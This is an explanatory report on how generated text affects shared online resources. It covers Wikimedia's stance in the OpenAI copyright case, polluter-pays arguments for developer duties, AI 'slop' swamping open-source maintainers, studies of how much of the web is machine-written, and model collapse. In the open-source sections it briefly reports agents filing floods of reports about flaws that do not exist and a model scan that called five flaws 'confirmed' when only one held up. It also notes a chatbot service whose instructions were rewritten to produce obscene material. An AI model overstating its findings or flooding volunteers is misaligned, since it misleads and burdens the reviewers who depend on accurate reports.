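The foundation asked for much less than these writers do when it set out what the law should require. On 29 October 2026 it submitted its brief in the New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the foundation argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. It also argued that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law, which puts it at odds with publishers who want OpenAI held liable from the moment it acquired their articles.

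According to TecStudio's *Wikimedia entra em ação de IA e copyright com proposta de meio-termo* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation would allow training without a licence when the result is something new and different from the sources. It would require a licence when a system retrieves copies of a work to answer a question and the answer replaces reading the original. For Wikipedia's text, that licence would require credit and share-alike.

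There are several reasons why the foundation, as a steward of the commons, might draw the line here, even though this allows training, the use for which companies took the most text.

Most importantly, a licence's conditions don't apply where the law already allows the use. If a court ruled that retrieval is fair use, no chatbot would have to follow Wikipedia's attribution rule when retrieving its text, which is when attribution is easiest and most useful. The Wikimedia Foundation loses less by giving up the condition for training, because it is much harder to credit sources for what a model writes from its parameters.

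Retrieval also affects the cycle of readers, editors and donors more than training does, because its answers compete directly with the page they draw on. Training has a much more diffuse effect on any one page. When a retrieved answer includes a link, the user at least has a way to reach the page.

The foundation also has uses for AI. Folha de S.Paulo notes that language models help volunteers find vandalism, copyright violations and articles that need work. A law against training without permission could deprive them of these tools. Because models help volunteers, Khattar and Kostakis go too far when they write that no value flows back from models to the commons.

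Wikipedia also needs other people's journalism. Its editors can't cite a newspaper that has closed, and they struggle to check one that has put everything behind a paywall. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that a ruling for blanket fair use could produce a more closed web with fewer secondary sources. The foundation therefore has reason to want chatbots to respect newspapers' licences as well as its own.

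The proposed line still leaves gaps. If a chatbot gives only the bridge's opening date, which copyright doesn't protect, its developer would probably have no legal duty to give credit even if Judge Stein adopted the foundation's whole argument. Share-alike is awkward for answers that blend sources. If a reply adapts a Wikipedia paragraph and a newspaper article together, the developer can't put the newspaper's wording under an open licence without the newspaper's consent. In its brief, the foundation also gives up copyright as a way to make developers contribute anything for training, so whatever they owe for that would have to come from conscience, new legislation or a contract.

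### Wikimedia Enterprise

The foundation already offers developers a contract through Wikimedia Enterprise, which it launched in 2021, with Google as the first paying customer. It later signed several AI companies. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* describes the service, which gives developers direct access to encyclopedia articles, images, dictionary entries and the structured facts in Wikidata, Wikimedia's database. A free plan has limited updates. Paying customers can get daily copies of the data, a live stream of volunteers' edits and help from technical staff, and can make far more requests.

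This differs from newspapers' licensing deals because the text is free to Google and everyone else. Customers pay for speed, convenient formats and reliability. A search company that wants this morning's correction to the bridge's opening date has good reason to buy the live stream, but a free download is enough for a developer that trains a model once a year.

The companies haven't disclosed what they pay. The foundation's accounts for the financial years ending in 2023 and 2024 show a few million dollars a year from the service, against more than 150 million in donations. The same article is therefore misleading when it ranks enterprise partnerships alongside donations as the foundation's chief source of revenue. The newer contracts have presumably raised income from the service since then.

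Tarkowski and Valdelli call Enterprise a crucial first step because it established that large commercial users should return something. But Khattar and Kostakis think the recent deals look uncomfortably close to enclosure, the process by which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. That comparison is strained while the text remains free to everyone. They are more convincing when they object that a few very large companies negotiated terms the public can't see, without meaningful oversight by the volunteers. They also say that the foundation began to pursue such deals only once scraping had become unsustainable, but Enterprise is older than ChatGPT.

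Wikimedia Enterprise does not provide most of what holders of this view want. Developers don't have to sign up, and those that refuse can still train on the same articles. The fees go to the Wikimedia Foundation, so editors receive no money and have no say in how customers use their work. A live feed can reduce the load on Wikipedia's servers if the customer stops crawling, but it doesn't bring readers back to the site. Because the contract terms are private, outsiders can't check whether customers have promised to credit Wikipedia more prominently than the licence requires.

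Larger fees would help with the server bill, but they would also risk making the Wikimedia Foundation dependent on a few large customers. Khattar and Kostakis therefore propose a cap on the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company or industry may supply. The foundation could easily absorb the loss of a customer that pays 1 percent of its costs. If one company paid a fifth, the foundation's managers might hesitate to slow that company's crawler.

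## The view that developers should answer for generated text

Supporters of the third view base developers' duties on the pages that people write with the developers' models. Others then have to read and check those pages, and paying for text and servers does nothing about that. Supporters of this view argue that whoever profits from an activity should prevent, reduce or pay for the damage it does to a resource other people depend on.

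### The polluter-pays principle

A paper mill that dumps its waste into a river avoids paying for a treatment plant, while people who fish downstream lose part of their catch. Economists call that loss an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. The mill's owners don't bear it, so they make more paper, and more waste, than they otherwise would. In the 1920s the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities according to the damage they do.

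The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a related rule in 1972, the polluter-pays principle. In 1974 it said that polluters should bear the expense of the prevention and control measures that public authorities introduce. Tobey and Smets (1996) explain in *The Polluter Pays Principle in the Context of Agriculture and the Environment* that the principle settles who pays and makes pollution part of the polluter's own costs. Meyer, in a history of the principle, notes that it had a moral side, while economists liked it because they expected polluters to pollute less if they had to pay.

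The OECD's polluter-pays principle covers the cost of preventing and controlling pollution, but doesn't by itself make polluters compensate everyone they harm. It also depends on an authority having decided which measures to require. Few authorities have done so for generated text, so people who hold this view rely mainly on the moral idea behind the principle.

Generating text harms nobody by itself, since a user can read a draft and delete it. The text becomes comparable to the mill's waste when someone puts it where other people have to deal with it. Readers may believe any errors in it, and volunteers have to check it. Developers may also train on it later, so they could be degrading their own training data.

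The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a single generated page, that is usually the person who asked for it, who can look up the bridge's opening date before posting. It may be the developer when there are millions of pages, because changing one default setting affects every user. The volunteer who finds a page later is almost never the one who could have avoided the error most cheaply.

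### An hour of checking for a minute of writing

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a hundred articles about bridges. At thirty seconds each, they are ready in under an hour. If a volunteer needs an hour to check each article's sources, checking them all takes a hundred hours. When people wrote every article by hand, the effort of writing limited the number of bad ones.

The best-documented case of this imbalance is open-source software, programs whose code anyone may read, reuse and try to improve. An outsider proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer, who has authority over the code, reads it and merges (accepts) or rejects it. Many maintainers are volunteers. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) treat reviewers' time and expertise as a commons, and argue that low-quality generated material, usually called "AI slop", is exhausting it. Contributors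 who submit such material get a longer list of contributions, while reviewers spend hours reading it.

In LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026), Marty Haught of Ruby Central, a non-profit that supports the Ruby programming language, said that reviewing security reports used to take perhaps 15 minutes and could now take a full day if 20 or 50 arrived in a week. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, partly because people can set up an agent that looks for bugs and files reports by itself.

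curl, a program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations, went through this early. It paid people who reported security flaws, and in 2025 its maintainers began to receive large numbers of plausible reports about flaws that didn't exist. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that he would charge the senders for the wasted time if he could. LWN, a news site about free software, recounts what he tried instead. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could simply open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. By then only one report in twenty or thirty was valid, down from about one in six, according to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*.

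Estimates of how common slop pull requests are vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. These came from only 76 projects, and two projects accounted for about 42 percent of them. The count is a minimum, because many maintainers reject bad work without labelling it. In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, maintainers estimate that 25 percent of incoming pull requests are slop, and 31 percent in large projects. Those figures are impressions, and overworked maintainers may well overestimate.

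Afroz and colleagues fitted a model to weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 from 294 widely used projects and used it to forecast 2025. Pull requests that year were 6.8 percent above the forecast, or about 27,000 extra. Maintainers merged roughly two in five pull requests from one-time contributors, 18 percent below the forecast of about one in two. But one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 or so extra pull requests a week, which doesn't fit the idea that passing strangers are flooding projects. The study also had no comparison group, so its estimates would include the effect of anything else that changed in 2025. The average project probably saw a modest increase that year, while a few well-known ones had serious trouble.

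Maintainers lose morale as well as time. Those who work on the game engine Godot reported exhaustion and low morale, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). One mentor whom Afroz and colleagues quote used to enjoy correcting beginners' mistakes because they came from a real effort to learn, but now felt like an unpaid checker for robots. Projects have also begun to exclude outsiders. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how GitHub, the main site where developers share code, now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have already added to the project. This saves the maintainers' time but excludes honest newcomers, who might have become the next maintainers.

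### What counts as pollution in text

Much generated text is accurate, as curl again shows. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring. Earlier in the year he had counted more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were now correct. He was working harder than ever and worried about his team's health, but AI tools had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. It would be odd to call a report pollution when it helps fix a real flaw in software that billions of devices run.

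"Pollution" most naturally means false text here, but it isn't obvious that it should mean only that. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that persuasive false text is cheap to produce, and that competition doesn't correct the problem because nearly all generative systems carry the same risk. But a true page that gives no sources can also waste an hour of a volunteer's time, because the volunteer has to find them.

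*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) uses "data pollution" in another sense, the loss of variety when models produce some kinds of content far more than others. This loss may matter a good deal for training data, but it is a poor basis for blaming anyone, because sameness is a property of a whole collection and no single page is at fault. Some sameness is also intended, as in encyclopedia articles.

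Hidden origin is a better candidate for the harm, since people use what they know about a text's author to decide how carefully to check it. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI at the outset in only 14 percent of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined. Without disclosure, reviewers have to guess, and for 117 of the pull requests the maintainer gave no reason except that the work looked generated. Some of those guesses may have been wrong. But readers would still have to check labeled text, and a well-sourced article does no damage merely because nobody knows how its author wrote it.

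The remaining issue is whether generated text can be verified. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code and found that they did not reject generated work as such. The reviewers wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the change. The paper distinguishes a correct change from a reviewable one. A correct change can take a long time to approve if it has no explanation and there is nobody to ask about it.

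The most useful definition combines this with the idea of an external cost. Text pollutes a shared resource when whoever adds it leaves other people with avoidable work checking it. An invented security flaw is pollution, because the sender could have tested the claim first. An accurate report that runs to hundreds of repetitive lines is a mixed case, because the flaw is worth knowing about but the padding is avoidable. Stenberg wouldn't call such a report slop, while Baltes and colleagues would apply the word to its verbosity, and the definition explains why each is partly right. Falsehood is one common source of avoidable work, and not knowing where the text came from makes that work harder. The definition also rightly covers careless human writers, since language models mainly changed how much one careless person can produce.

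### Who should answer for a page

Developers' most likely objection is that it is their users who publish the text. LWN reaches much the same conclusion in its account of curl, that the real problem is humans who find it easy to submit reports. To separate the parties, suppose a travel company builds a page-writing tool on another firm's model, and a hotel owner uses it to post a page that gives the wrong opening date for the bridge.

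| Party | In the example | What it can most easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | Mark the text, and set cautious defaults for every user |
| Deployer | The travel company | Ask for sources, limit volume, keep records |
| Publisher | The hotel owner | Check this page before it goes online |

One company can have two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and also runs ChatGPT.

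The OECD's own rules give the objection some support. The party responsible for an accident at a hazardous site is the operator, who is legally in charge of the installation and of running it properly. The operator is normally not whoever built the boiler. By analogy, the hotel owner or the travel company should answer for the page.

But product law doesn't always excuse the maker. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and omitting that alternative makes the product unsafe. Foreseeable risks can include some misuse, such as standing on the top step of a ladder. This law mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't compensate a volunteer for a lost afternoon. But it supplies a sensible test for a moral duty, which is whether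 a different design would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

Developers can foresee bulk submissions more easily than individual errors, such as a wrong date on a hotel's website, and they can't be expected to catch every one of those errors. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), the maintainer Neil describes how a job-seeker can ask Anthropic's model Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, without using or caring about any of the software. GitHub displays contributions on a user's profile, where recruiters look. A developer whose agents can do this has good reason to expect that people will use them for it.

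Developers also warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that this shifts the work of checking onto users, though it accepts that lawyers, for example, are rightly responsible for what they file in court. A warning is an even weaker answer to the volunteer, who neither saw it nor chose to use the chatbot.

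The Goan's *When AI Produces Illegal Content, Who Bears Responsibility?* proposes sharing responsibility in layers, with each party answering for the risks it can reasonably control, and more falling on those closest to the harm. These two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when an agent is involved. Someone who tells an agent to hunt for bugs is closest to the reports it files but may understand almost nothing in them. Robinson told Axios that many people who submit bug reports now can't answer maintainers' questions about them. Control seems the better test, and in this case it would make the agent's designer responsible as well as its user.

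According to HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a Shanghai court convicted the people behind the chatbot service Alien Chat, who had rewritten a language model's standing instructions so that it would produce obscene material. This verdict also placed responsibility on those who controlled the instructions, whom this report calls the deployer. The appeal court had postponed its hearing to get expert testimony. Careless encyclopedia text is not a crime, so the case is relevant here only for how it assigns responsibility. Lui and Miglionico argue that the law should require safeguards from both developers and social media platforms against deepfake scams, in which victims lose money.

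People can also expect less of a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because it has less control over how others use the model. Other people can run the model on their own machines and remove any restriction they dislike. The developer can still choose careful defaults, but it can't watch for bulk posting or cut off the person doing it.

### One developer's share

Another objection is that a single developer makes no visible difference. If one company closed, its users would move to a rival and the web would look much the same.

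Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

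Shelly Kagan gave a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argued that many small contributions do nothing, but one of them crosses a threshold and does a lot of harm. Since nobody knows in advance which one it will be, each carries a small chance of a large harm, and that is reason enough to avoid it. Julia Nefsky objected that some harms may have no such threshold. The harm to reviewers does seem to have one, since a team can absorb a few more bad reports each month until it gives up and closes the channel, as curl did with its payments.

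The harm from volume may grow more smoothly. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models the harm that generated content does to everyone searching a platform as β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of generated content and β and η set how strongly it matters. Under this formula, each extra page adds less harm than the one before, so on an already crowded platform one developer's latest million pages would do less harm than the first million did. But the shape of the curve is an assumption of the model, which leaves out the point at which volunteers quit.

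The objection applies much better to an individual user than to a large developer. A company with as many users as OpenAI can easily make a visible difference by changing a default. The claim that rivals would fill the gap is more serious, but it concerns how much good a company could do by acting alone. The company is still responsible for the text it generates, just as a mill owner who fouls a river is responsible even if another mill would have opened on the same spot.

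### Duties that would follow

Holders of this view most often say that developers should mark generated text, because asking people to declare it works badly. Besides curl's experience, they can point to the Linux Foundation's survey, in which about one in five contributors never mention their use of AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The Linux kernel project asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by:" that names the tool and model. An AI developer's tool could add this line automatically. Baltes and colleagues would also attach the tool's log of prompts and changes to each pull request. They recognise that this misses text pasted from a chat window, so they want projects to demand the same evidence of checking for every contribution, whether a person or a tool wrote it.

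A mark is useful only if other people can read it. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues argue in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024) that the public needs reliable ways to identify generated content, which creates new obligations for media and technology companies. Editors could use a recognition tool to decide what to check first, but it wouldn't show whether the text was correct, so marking and recognition reduce the harm only indirectly.

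Limits on bulk posting by agents address avoidable work more directly. By default, an agent could ask its user to read and approve each submission, stop after a few, and follow the rules of the project it writes to. Projects often don't have rules on AI yet. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Most of those policies allowed AI assistance, so an agent that obeyed them could still do much of its work. This duty is easy to meet for a company that runs its own agents, and the case for it looks stronger than for any of the others.

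Paying for clean-up is harder to get right. A tax on all generated text would charge someone drafting a private letter at the same rate as someone flooding a project with false reports. Voluntary contributions avoid that problem but may not match the damage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business have pledged $12.5 million through the Open Source Security Foundation, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Stenberg wants companies that use curl in their products to pay for more developers.

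Help in kind can create work too. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl for Stenberg's team. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of checking the team accepted one. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes a related problem with paying people for content. If a platform can't recognise generated text, the payments may attract more of it. A clean-up fund would therefore do better to pay reviewers than people who supply content.

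## How much of the web is machine-written, and whether models suffer

The cost of cleaning up the web depends partly on how much machine-written text it contains. Estimates published since 2025 range from 10 to 50 percent, largely because researchers counted different things. If this text makes later models worse, developers also have a reason of their own to keep the web clean.

### What the studies counted

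The estimate of 24 percent for August 2026 comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives going back to January 2019. They included every language but dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words. Because well-connected sites are rare, they took extra pages from them and reweighted the sample to match the archive. If their model's assumptions about detector errors hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 22.9 and 24.4 percent. Growth has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

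A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower figure. It took 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl archives and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of the pages from July 2026.

Other researchers looked only at new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled the earliest saved copies of pages in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. They found that a model had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published English sites by mid-2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite reports that about half of new articles have been mostly machine-written since early 2025, based on a sample of 55,400 English articles and listicles.

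*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted whole sites, examining 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites to find those where models had written most of the prose. These made up 20.9 percent of the sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, every language | August 2026 | 24% |
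| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He, Ardi and colleagues | English sites with mostly generated prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

All of these figures are far below the 90 percent of online content that Europol, the EU's police agency, predicted in 2022 would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Most of the studies also count pages that a model only edited. The 24 percent may well include a page that a hotel owner wrote herself and asked a chatbot to improve.

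### Detector errors

All five studies rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a model produced a text. A detector can flag a page that a person wrote or miss one that a model wrote. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages it correctly leaves alone, and its sensitivity is the share of generated pages it catches. The share it flags is therefore a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

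flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of all pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If it catches 80 percent of machine-written pages, their true share is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 11.4 percent. If it catches only half of them, the same flag rate implies a true share of (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.50 − 0.01), or about 18.4 percent.

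Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because people wrote almost everything on the web before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram, a freely available detector, on web archives from 2019 to 2021 and treated every flag as a mistake. They had set it to flag 1 percent of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the archived English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so the detector was probably reacting to page templates.

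Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a reliable list of which live pages are machine-written. Researchers therefore have to test detectors on text they generate themselves, which may not resemble what people publish. In such tests, Open Pangram detected between 66 and 100 percent of the English text, depending on the collection. It detected only 36 percent in other languages, in a test that used models from around 2023. The estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less reliable than the one for English.

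Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. In their fitted model, the denominator of the formula above was close to zero for Binoculars, so it flagged generated pages hardly more often than human ones. This casts doubt on the estimate by He, Ardi and colleagues, who rely on Binoculars. They partly address the problem by discarding short or repetitive pages and combining the scores of 15 pages from each site. In their tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites and missed about 2 percent of generated ones. But they made the generated test sites themselves, and they acknowledge that inexpensive detectors fail on text from the newest models. They therefore call their figure of 20.9 percent a lower bound.

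The other four studies all use some version of Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, the free and commercial versions of Pangram classified 96 percent of 62,370 pages the same way. But two detectors that each flag few pages will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

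Detector errors that hardly affect an overall estimate can be serious for one author. He, Ardi and colleagues give the example of a web where 5 percent of sites are mostly generated. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites, about one flagged site in six is a mistake, even if the detector catches every generated site. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

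### Why the figures differ

Most of the spread comes from the age of the pages. An archive from July 2026 includes many pages that date from 2012 and haven't changed since. Using the same detector, Bestvater and colleagues calculated a share of 10 percent for all pages and 35 percent for those dated after ChatGPT's release. The second figure happens to match the one from Dolezal and colleagues, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

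Graphite's figure is probably higher because it covers only articles, which companies publish in large numbers to attract search traffic. Graphite also found that the share had stayed near half for five quarters, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth. Both findings can be right, because if models write half of new articles every year, the generated share of the whole web keeps rising as old pages disappear. Other kinds of page, such as shop and service pages, may also be catching up.

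Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained generated text in August 2026, more than three times Pew's figure for a month earlier. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and the difference remains unexplained. Pew didn't correct its count for detector errors, but those errors alone could explain the difference only if the detector caught just 28 percent or so of generated English pages, and it caught far more than that in tests.

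Page length probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which left about 58 percent of the archived pages. Pew mentions no minimum length. If English pages followed the same pattern and the dropped pages contained no generated text, 32.8 percent of the remaining pages would be about 19 percent of all English pages. Pew also used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which includes leftover menus, and set a different threshold for flagging pages. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, it seems safest to say that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain generated text.

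### Where the generated text is

Generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which counts the links to a site and gives more weight to those from well-linked sites. Generated text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia, WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a French roofing contractor, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, accounted for about 79 percent of the growth in generated text since December 2021.

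The machine-written share was 29.5 percent on .com addresses, 14.6 percent on .org and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. Pew's percentages are lower, but the order is similar. The share was 17.0 percent on pages with no English, about half that on English-only pages, but this comparison is uncertain because the detector is weak in other languages.

Much of the motive seems to be commercial. He, Ardi and colleagues found that sites with mostly generated text are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal. Many have the same owner. Such sites made up 13.6 percent of the sites Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025, and about two-thirds of the searches had at least one in the top 20 results. Graphite says that generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. The two findings cover different search services and kinds of question, so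 it is hard to say how often readers encounter generated text.

### Whether the web has become less varied or less accurate

We can't judge whether a page is harmful from its origin alone. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about generated text. They measured 33 monthly samples of new pages and checked whether each measure correlated with the share of generated text. They also surveyed about 300 American adults on each complaint.

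They found evidence that the web is becoming less varied. They converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the pages in each month's sample were. Similarity rose with the share of generated pages (correlation 0.47), and generated pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were. New pages also became more cheerful as the generated share rose (correlation 0.56).

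These correlations are limited evidence because the generated share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily over the same months would also correlate with it. The direct comparison between generated and other pages is better evidence, but its result may partly reflect the pages' subjects. Roofing contractors' pages, for example, would be fairly similar whoever wrote them.

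Three-quarters of the people surveyed agreed that they were encountering more false information as AI content spread, but Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the AI-generated share of the web and factual errors. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people each checked claims from five pages. The result therefore depends on about 250 page checks over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. This is good evidence against a dramatic rise in errors, but a test this small could easily miss a modest one.

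They also found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 percent of those surveyed believed there was one. Nor did they find that pages had significantly fewer links or more padding. So not all of the machine-written quarter of the web is pollution, in the sense of leaving other people with avoidable checking. Much of it may be about as accurate as what, say, a roofing contractor would otherwise have posted. But these averages are little help in judging the effect of a bad page where people depend on it, such as in an encyclopedia.

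### How a model can collapse

Generated text might still damage the models trained on it. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and a simple experiment with a normal distribution (a bell curve) shows how collapse can happen.

Suppose you fit a bell curve to 100 measurements, using their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. You then draw 100 new values from the curve, discard the old ones and fit again. On average, the new values lie slightly closer to their own average than to that of the curve they came from, so the expected variance falls by 1 percent each round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37 percent (0.99^100) of what it was.

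Rare values decline the most in frequency. At first, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the average. If the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original level and the average hasn't moved, only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that same distance. For a language model, rare values might correspond to text in an unusual dialect or about the history of a small bridge.

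The 1 percent figure applies when the person fitting the curve divides by 100 to get the variance. Many statisticians would divide by 99, which keeps the expected variance constant. Most runs still narrow in that case, but a few very wide ones keep the average from falling.

Something similar happens with words. Xie and Hu explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that a model in a fully closed loop eventually produces a single token. Each token's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original text. Surnames in an isolated village can die out the same way, without anyone preferring one name to another. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik and colleagues prove for a simple statistical model of language that training only on generated text always ends in collapse. They also find that mixing in human text can prevent a large drift if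 the developer carefully limits the amount of generated text.

### Keeping the old text

The bell-curve experiment discards the old data after every round, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse no longer occurs if each round's generated data is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Suppose a developer estimates one number, such as the average length of the world's bridges, from a batch of measurements, with an expected squared error of 1. If the developer then replaces the batch each round with new values generated from the latest estimate, each new estimate adds another 1 to the expected squared error, which reaches 100 by the hundredth estimate.

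Now suppose the developer keeps everything. In round two the new batch is half of the data, so its error moves the estimate only half as far and adds a quarter to the squared error. In round three it is a third of the data and adds a ninth. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend this result to a broad family of statistical models. The limit holds even though the real measurements shrink to a tiny part of the data.

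This result makes disaster seem less likely, but generated data still compares poorly with real data. A hundred batches of real measurements would have cut the squared error to 0.01. With one real batch and 99 generated ones, the error is about 1.63, 63 percent higher than with the real batch alone. In this example the generated data did limited harm but no good, and a developer who mistook it for new evidence would have paid to process 99 useless batches.

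### When a small share is enough

Some researchers are more worried because of that lost improvement. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that mixing real and generated data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Giving the generated data less weight doesn't help either, unless the weighting removes nearly all of it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result that a generated share as small as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving with more data.

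As a simplified example, suppose 0.1 percent of the bridge measurements come from a source whose readings are always 10 metres too high. With enough data, random errors cancel out, but the average stays about 1 centimetre too high however many measurements the developer adds. On this definition the estimate has collapsed because it has stopped improving, even though few people would mind an error of 1 centimetre.

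The theory doesn't establish how large the equivalent error is for a language model. Dohmatob and colleagues worked mainly with regression, which fits a simple formula to data, and with simplified neural networks. They found that generated data that differs a lot from real data generally harms larger models more, but that very large ones can become more robust again. Generated text on the web also isn't wrong in one consistent direction, because people use different models and correct some of what they publish.

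Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the disagreement is largely over what "model collapse" means. They found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers use the term for errors that grow without limit, some for any increase in error, and others for the loss of rare material. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same plateau as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

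Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data, which developers don't do in practice. They add that total collapse would be extremely slow. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome survives grows with the amount and variety of data. They calculate that, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

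That calculation is right about total collapse, but rare facts can still disappear. Suppose only one page in a very large collection gives the opening date of a small bridge. If someone replaces the collection with an equally large random sample from it, drawing each page independently, the date has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round. Keeping the original text prevents this, but facts recorded only recently are in few archives. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models will lose some rare material and that minority groups may bear more of the loss, but they don't know how much will be lost or how fast.

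### Models that learn from each other

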